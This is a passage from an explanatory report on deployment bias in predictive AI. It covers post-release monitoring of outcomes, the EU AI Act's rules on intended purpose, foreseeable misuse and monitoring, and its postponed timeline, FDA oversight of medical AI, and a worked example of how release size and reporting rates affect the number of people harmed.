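Recording outcomes is harder than recording inputs. A practitioner at an online retailer told Leest and colleagues that changes in business results were difficult to trace to changes in the model because so much else changes at the same time. Acting on a model's predictions can also hide the outcomes needed to test them. If a school helps every pupil whom a model flags, it cannot observe how those pupils would have done without help.

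Two of the seven groups dealt with this by not acting on predictions for a small share of cases, which continues the silent run after release. Two other groups said that regulation or the risk of losses ruled this out. Withholding help from pupils would also be hard to justify, unless the school had too few places for everyone and could assign them by lottery.

Better tools may not solve these problems. Leest and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had no monitoring tools or had built their own, and Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review found that researchers had tested very few of the published tools in live systems. Tracking what staff do after a prediction is simpler, and a hospital can often do it with the records it already keeps.

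### European law

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these methods into law. Its *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended by its provider (usually the company that develops it), "including the specific context and conditions of use". The definition covers sales material as well as instructions and technical documents, so a vendor that advertises a score to sentencing judges can't rely on a disclaimer in the manual.

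The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended use. For example, a detective might predictably treat a face recognition match as an identification.

Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. *Article 72*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires them to "actively and systematically" collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime, which may come from the organizations that use the system. The wording doesn't make clear how much a provider must find out about what people do, and a company could collect plenty of accuracy figures without learning that nurses ignore the flags.

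The monitoring duty is weakest in policing because, under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, monitoring should not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities. There are good reasons to keep details of investigations secret, but those records may be the only way for a vendor to learn that a match led straight to an arrest.

Most of these rules have little practical force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems:

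| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

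The amendment sets no separate date for the monitoring duty, so the duty formally applies from the Act's general date of August 2, 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so the duty will probably cover few systems before then.

The Act's treatment of older systems creates a larger gap. If a company sells a high-risk system before the requirements apply, and the system isn't intended for public authorities, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Deployment bias often arises without such a change. A private lender could buy a scoring model in 2027 and use it in increasingly harmful ways for ten years without changing its design.

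The amendment also affects who must share information when a system gets a new use. If another organization turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, that organization takes over as provider, and the original company must help it, for example by describing the system's known limitations and failures. But the original company has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the organization that most needs this information may not get it.

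Within limits, the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems test them in real-world conditions before selling them, either alone or with a prospective customer. This could help providers find false assumptions about a workplace while they can still change the design.

The EU delayed the requirements partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had come out that month and that the others were still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment only postponed the problem without solving it. Clear standards would make compliance cheaper, but a hospital can record which alerts its nurses answer without a European standard, so the delay is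 a poor reason to put off that kind of monitoring.

### American rules for medical AI

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI in general. For medical AI, the FDA relies largely on its rules for all medical devices. Manufacturers must report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, including through user error. But someone first has to connect the harm with the device. If a nurse has no time to answer a sepsis alert and the patient dies, the death may look like an ordinary death from sepsis.

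The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a device, which lets the manufacturer retrain its model within agreed limits without applying again each time. This makes it easier to respond to distribution shift, but a plan for updating the model does not control how a hospital uses the predictions.

In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use, including how people interact with them. These are the right questions for finding deployment bias, but the request does not require manufacturers to measure anything.

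### Speed and who bears the risk

All these methods take time, which delays the benefits of a useful system. Supporters of early release also argue that a million users will find a problem much faster than any test can. Critics reply that those users bear the harm, which can be true even if they do find problems faster.

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week. The company notices after ten reports and then needs two weeks to fix the problem. If one victim in ten reports the harm, about 100 people will have suffered it before the company notices, however many users it has. With better monitoring, the company might hear about half the cases and notice after 20:

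| Users | Share of harms reported | Time until the company notices | Harmed before it notices | Harmed during the fix | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 100 weeks | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 1 week | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 20 weeks | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1.4 days | 20 | 200 | 220 |

With the larger release, the company finds the problem 100 times faster, but more people are harmed because so many are using the chatbot during the fix. Better reporting helps in both cases. With the small release, it cuts the number of people harmed by almost four fifths and the time to find the problem from nearly two years to less than five months. With the large release, a faster fix would help more than faster reporting. A company that can restore an old version within a day is therefore in a better position to release early than one that has to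 retrain its model.

The example leaves out the chatbot's benefits. If the chatbot also prevented three equally serious harms per 10,000 users each week, keeping it from a million people would result in far more harm than it avoided. A company can make this argument only if it has measured the benefit, and measuring it usually requires the kind of trial that early release skips. For a tool with small or uncertain benefits, a few months of silent running and a trial on two wards are a small burden by comparison.

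The risk may also be unfair even when the total benefits outweigh the harms, since the people who benefit may not be the ones who suffer. A chatbot user can choose whether to try it and can stop. Kimberlee Williams did not choose to take part in a test of face recognition and gained nothing from its use, so the benefits to other people are a much weaker justification for exposing her to its mistakes.
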